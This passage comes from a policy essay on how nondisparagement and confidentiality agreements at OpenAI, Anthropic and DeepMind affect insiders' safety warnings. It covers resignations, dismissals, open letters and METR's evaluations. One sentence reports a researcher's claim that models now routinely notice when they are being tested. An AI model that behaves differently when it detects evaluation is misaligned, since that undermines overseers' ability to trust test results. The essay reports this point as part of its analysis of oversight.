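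A strong motive to warn can counteract a silence clause. A person who thinks a model could kill thousands of people will accept a much larger risk than someone with a complaint about her manager. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth. A silence clause may therefore have little effect on the most alarmed researchers and a larger effect on those with moderate concerns, whose views may be just as well informed. The Glassdoor results offer some support for this. After the laws, two-star reviews rose by about 14 percent and three-star reviews by about 7 percent, so people with milder complaints had also been staying silent. If the same is true in AI, the public hears too much from people with extreme views and too little from those who think a company is mostly careful but made one serious mistake.

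The state laws covered unlawful conduct at work, and the extra reviews and articles were largely about jobs, lawsuits and crime, so they do not show that staff would reveal more about risky products if the law freed them to. Researchers who expect to keep working in AI may also have reasons for silence that no change in contract law would remove, such as loyalty to colleagues or a belief that they can do more from inside.

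The effect is probably larger than the few percent in the Glassdoor and news studies for a researcher who still has equity at risk, and probably smaller for one whose company has released her in writing. Nobody has measured either group, so these estimates rest on a judgment about which differences matter most.

Even a moderate effect on each person can matter if few people know the secret. Suppose four people know that a model failed its safety test, and each has a 20 percent chance of telling an outsider if no clause forbids it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 59 percent. If a silence clause cuts each person's chance to 10 percent, that figure falls to 34 percent. If 40 people knew, it would be above 98 percent with or without the clause. In practice, people watch what their colleagues do, so a few who stay silent may lead the rest to do the same.

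## What insiders have disclosed and what outsiders still cannot see

When OpenAI released its former staff from their nondisparagement clauses in May 2024, it created a rough test of whether such clauses had been keeping AI insiders quiet. Former employees criticised the company more afterwards, and by autumn 2026 researchers were resigning from AI companies with warnings that millions of people read. But some of the best-known critics had never signed such a clause, and most of what they published was opinion. To check those opinions, outsiders would need test results and records of release decisions, which ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover.

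### Before and after the 2024 release

Several people who criticised OpenAI by name before the release had not signed its exit agreement. Kokotajlo had refused to. Geoffrey Irving, later research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, posted a critical thread when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He had not signed either, according to a correction to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote in May 2024, six days before the release, that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He had only just left and may not have signed anything yet.

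One would expect this pattern if the clause worked, but it is based on only three people. The 2024 count of former staff who said they were free to speak adds little evidence because so few did. A handful, including Gretchen Krueger and Evan Hubinger, said they had never been bound.

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI's reversal. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat. The signers wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

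Seven people gave their names. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and so did two who had left. Current staff could lose their jobs, so their anonymity is not evidence about exit agreements. The anonymity of the two former employees is more interesting, because OpenAI had just said it was releasing people like them from those agreements. They may have doubted the release, or they may have had other reasons to stay anonymous that it could not remove.

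The signers' main complaint had also shifted from disparagement to broad confidentiality agreements, which, they wrote, "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted by Sayidali and colleagues). They asked AI companies to accept four principles. Two and a half years later, the companies and the law have met them only in part.

| What the signers asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
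| No agreements against criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for it | OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped their standard clauses but keep mutual ones; older DeepMind contracts still have theirs |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but they need not pass reports to outsiders |
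| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Varies by company; some Anthropic staff criticise it openly, while three dismissed OpenAI researchers say their former colleagues are afraid to |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other routes have failed | No clear protection for private AI staff in the United States; some in Britain and the EU |

The letter's signers warned of entrenched inequality, manipulation, and a loss of control that might end in human extinction, but they described no particular model, test or decision as evidence. The technology newsletter Platformer responded with a piece called *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The question was fair, although the signers had already given one answer when they complained about confidentiality.

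Over the next year former employees spoke more specifically about OpenAI's conduct, mostly drawing on what they could lawfully discuss. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. William Saunders testified to the Senate in September. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying the nonprofit mission that had drawn them there. Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported, former staff signed another open letter on OpenAI's restructuring.

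Fortune names five people who took part in both. Kokotajlo and Krueger had never been bound, and Steven Adler left in late 2024, after OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard papers. Jacob Hilton is the clearest case of someone who signed the exit agreement, obtained a release and then criticised the company publicly. His case shows that the release freed people to do things the contract had forbidden, but not what he would have done under the old terms, particularly since he had read them more narrowly than the people who compiled the count did.

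Other things changed at the same time. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months, so more former employees had something to say. The attempt to remove Altman had also led the general press to cover OpenAI's internal disputes, and the company's plan to restructure let critics raise objections in a lawsuit and with two state attorneys general. Ending the clause probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from the rest because no comparable group of AI researchers stayed bound while everything else about their situation changed in the same way.

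### The warnings of 2026

The public record of 2026 suggests that silence terms no longer suppress most criticism. In February a researcher left OpenAI and wrote in the *New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT had "a potential for manipulating users", as quoted in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. At about the same time Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril." He also hinted that the organisation struggled to let its principles guide its actions, according to 10News.

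On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The 2024 letter had 13 signatories. The new letter is good evidence that large numbers of AI staff will take a public position on danger, but weaker evidence that they will criticise their employers, because they could support the request without accusing any company and signing was safer in such a large group.

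The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in a thread of seven posts. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Within five days the thread had 169 million views, 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

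People who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Given these responses, Anthropic is plainly not enforcing silence about the general danger of its work. But that kind of statement does less harm to Anthropic than a former employee's account of a specific failure would, because Anthropic has itself long argued that AI is dangerous.

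In *Scoop*, an Axios article (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he was free to speak because he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had been there four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. He therefore gave up pay he had not yet earned, which was a smaller sacrifice than losing vested units, as Kokotajlo had been prepared to do. The article mentions no exit agreement.

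Coxon still owned OpenAI equity when he wrote the post accusing the company of irresponsibility. Under the exit papers OpenAI used before May 2024, someone who had signed could have lost their equity for such a post. Coxon appears to have left in spring 2026, about two years after OpenAI withdrew those terms. His post is one of the better signs that the withdrawal mattered in practice, though OpenAI has never clearly promised to let critics sell their shares.

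Less than a month later, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of nuclear power plants. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

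Few people can have known more than Robinson about the gap between OpenAI's tests and its published accounts of them. The arguments the press reported from his essay were about the company's culture and methods, and his main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. He probably did not face a nondisparagement clause when he left, because OpenAI had dropped it. He would still have owed the company confidentiality, and an essay about culture is the kind of warning someone bound by that duty can give.

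Coxon's account is similarly limited. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. He also said that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, which researchers had already discussed publicly. His testimony is valuable evidence of what people inside these companies believe, but a regulator could learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular model is safe to release.

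### Dismissals, policies and missing surveys

The dismissals of 2026 are the strongest evidence of a continuing problem, though the companies dispute all of it. The safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and she denies the reasons given for her firing. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage other employees because almost nobody can prove retaliation. That is plausible, but an employee may also be unable to prove retaliation because the employer had a good reason for the dismissal.

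On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more safety staff, whom the newspaper later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal's sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the organisation or say what the information contained.

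Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluation group. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three researchers said in a joint letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

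In the same letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that the company's messages about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" in ways that had been normal until the week before (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

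Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a sound rule about how staff send files to outsiders and enforce it more strictly against people whose findings embarrass it. To judge the dispute, someone would have to see the messages to METR, the rule, and how OpenAI treated earlier breaches. OpenAI holds most of that evidence. The researchers' claim about frightened colleagues comes from people with an obvious grievance, though they probably know those colleagues well.

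The case does not depend on an exit agreement. None of the three appears to have complained about one, and all criticised OpenAI publicly within days of the news. If the firings discouraged others, it was through the threat of losing a job over ordinary confidentiality rules. California's SB 53 might not have helped, because it does not list private evaluators like METR among those to whom staff may safely report danger.

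Published policies give outsiders another way to judge how a company treats people who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so after press reports about its nondisparagement terms. Outsiders can check a published policy for gaps, such as covering illegal conduct but not lawful dangers. But the events of 2026 show that a published policy reveals little about how a company will act in a dispute, since the company with the most openly documented rules also has the most contested dismissals.

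A good survey would be more informative than policies or dismissals. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of frontier AI staff whether they had withheld a safety concern and what their main reason was. Such a survey would be hard to run because the people most worried about a silence clause might not respond, and an advocacy group that recruits volunteers through its network will hear mainly from those who already want to speak. A researcher could reduce the problem by promising anonymity that even the survey's staff cannot break, and by asking the same questions of people who left before and after May 2024.

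### Other reasons for silence

A nondisparagement clause keeps less of what insiders know from the public than its wording suggests. The former OpenAI employee at METR explained in a comment under the 2024 count that a confidentiality agreement already forbids criticism based on anything a person saw only inside the company. The nondisparagement clause matters mainly when the criticism rests on public information. If Ines had no nondisparagement clause, she could publish her essay but still not the test result.

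Companies can also limit what current staff publish. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for his departure in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had described a chilling effect on research about AI risk. Some review is unavoidable, since a paper can reveal a valuable method by accident. But an employee whose papers on risk keep stalling in review may stop writing them, leaving no finished papers to publish if the company later lifts its restrictions.

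The informal penalties are harder to document. The METR employee said that a company may, for example, become less keen to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Someone who could tolerate the other penalties might still stay quiet to protect those friends. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that a reassigned safety leader had at one point been the only person in a safety role at the company with any real power. The employee spoke anonymously, months after OpenAI had released former staff from their non-disparagement obligations. Loyalty to former colleagues, or the hope of working with them again, would explain the anonymity at least as well as fear of a lawsuit.

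Unsold shares give people a reason to stay quiet even if no contract threatens to take them away. The direct financial effect on the holder is small. If Ines published something that cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 0.1 percent, she would lose $2,000 on her $2 million stake, while all shareholders together would lose $1.5 billion. This helps explain why a company might care a great deal about a remark that costs the speaker little. The larger influence on the holder is probably psychological, because a person whose savings depend on a company has a reason to think well of it.

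Removing that influence is not always easy. The METR employee sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest and would have sold it sooner, but the company held only occasional sales. She said OpenAI had not let her donate the equity or give it to a colleague. In 2021 she had instead made a binding pledge to give away 80 percent of the proceeds. Hilton pointed out that several jobs in AI policy and evaluation require people to give up such holdings. Such a requirement removes one reason for silence if the company lets people comply.

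Exit terms probably kept some former OpenAI staff from criticising the company before 2024, and they may still deter criticism from people with mutual nondisparagement clauses or old DeepMind contracts. Since then, ordinary confidentiality and the fear of losing a job or a colleague's goodwill have probably hidden more safety information than nondisparagement clauses have. But the clauses are much easier to abolish, because nobody needs them to protect a secret.

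### Secrets and criticism

The companies have a strong case for keeping model weights and dangerous methods confidential, and staff cannot always tell which details would help an attacker. OpenAI's remark about trust also applies beyond its own dispute. If each employee decides which outsiders may see sensitive files, the company soon loses track of who has them, even when every recipient means well.

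None of this justifies a ban on criticism. A nondisparagement clause allows a former employee to praise the company's next model but not to say that she wouldn't trust it. A company lawyer might object that her criticism hints at secret test results and that listeners believe it because she used to work there, but both points apply equally to her praise. A clause written to protect secrets would restrict what she reveals, whether or not it was flattering.

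A better argument for the clause is fairness, since a critic can make a false charge that the company could disprove only by publishing confidential material. But the company can also sue over a damaging falsehood, or show the material to an independent evaluator who reports whether the charge is true. Employees face the same problem, because they often cannot disprove a company's reassuring statement without breaking their own duty of confidentiality.

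A company that pays severance has an ordinary commercial reason for asking for silence, since it wants the dispute to end. That is reasonable for a dispute over a bonus but less so for warnings about danger, because the people at risk receive none of the money and have no part in the agreement. One commenter under the 2024 count drew roughly the right line, accepting contracts that stop insights into building more capable AI from spreading but rejecting contracts "which disallow criticism of AI orgs (and especially not surprise ones)".

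OpenAI and Anthropic in effect conceded that they don't need nondisparagement clauses when they removed them from their standard exit papers in 2024 and kept the confidentiality terms. Both companies have since grown enormously, and neither appears to have reported a leak that the old clause would have prevented. Google has said it does not plan to enforce the old DeepMind clauses after people leave, which makes it harder to believe that it needs them either.

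### Reports and evaluators in place of insiders

If confidentiality has to stay, outsiders need some other way to learn what insiders know. Laws such as SB 53 now require companies to publish safety frameworks and reports, and some companies invite independent evaluators to review unpublished evidence. These arrangements have advantages over resignation letters, because an evaluator can see data from a whole company, apply the same method each time, and publish without losing a career. Coxon's readers could not test whether the fears he described among his colleagues were justified.

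METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, shows what an evaluator can add and what limits it faces. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. People who read only the company's report would have got the wrong impression, which METR corrected without relying on a leak.

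Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. A safety-minded regulator might well have agreed with that reason, but the redactions still left readers to take METR's word for its main finding. No exit agreement or nondisparagement clause caused this, and abolishing all such clauses would not have made the missing evidence public, because Anthropic would still have had the right to keep it confidential.

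An evaluator's access also depends on the company's consent, and the company can narrow or end it. The three researchers OpenAI fired urged it to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. Those monitors need more than formal access. METR, which published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, could investigate an event like that far better if employees explained which records mattered and what they meant. If other OpenAI staff conclude from Korbak's dismissal that a frank conversation with METR can get them fired, future evaluators may receive every document they ask for and still not know what else to request.

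Insiders can also see things that seldom reach a safety report, such as a test that a manager cancelled, a colleague's objection, or a result that changed after a deadline moved. Robinson wrote the reports for 12 launches, then said in a public essay that the approach behind those launches was bound to fail from time to time. That judgment would have been out of place in the reports.

Evaluators often come from the companies they study. The 2024 count named former OpenAI staff then working at the American and British AI safety institutes and at private evaluation groups. According to the count, nobody could evaluate a company well while legally bound not to criticise it. Hilton doubted that the clauses had much effect on official work, since people in such roles already avoid attacking companies to seem neutral, but he agreed that holding such a role while bound by a clause was a serious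 matter if the public did not know. A government institute could easily settle the question by asking new staff to disclose any such agreement and by refusing to let them assess a company that would not release them from it.

The public has to draw its conclusions partly from silence, and silence terms distort those conclusions. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a model passed or failed its safety test. Four people inside would know of a failure, and each would independently have a 20 percent chance of revealing it. Nobody would raise a false alarm. If the outsider hears nothing, the chance that the model failed is:

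(0.5 × 0.8⁴) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5) = 29%

If a silence clause has cut each person's chance of speaking to 10 percent, the answer rises to 40 percent. Agreements that forbid people to mention them do a particular harm, because an outsider who does not know about the clause will still estimate 29 percent and feel safer than the evidence warrants.

The METR employee favoured a system in which a company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of capability until it had specific safeguards. Staff could then attach anonymous objections that everyone could read. A lack of objections would be informative, at least where enough people knew the facts for an objector to stay hidden. If only four people had seen the test results, the company could probably guess who had objected, so all four would need legal protection as well as anonymity.
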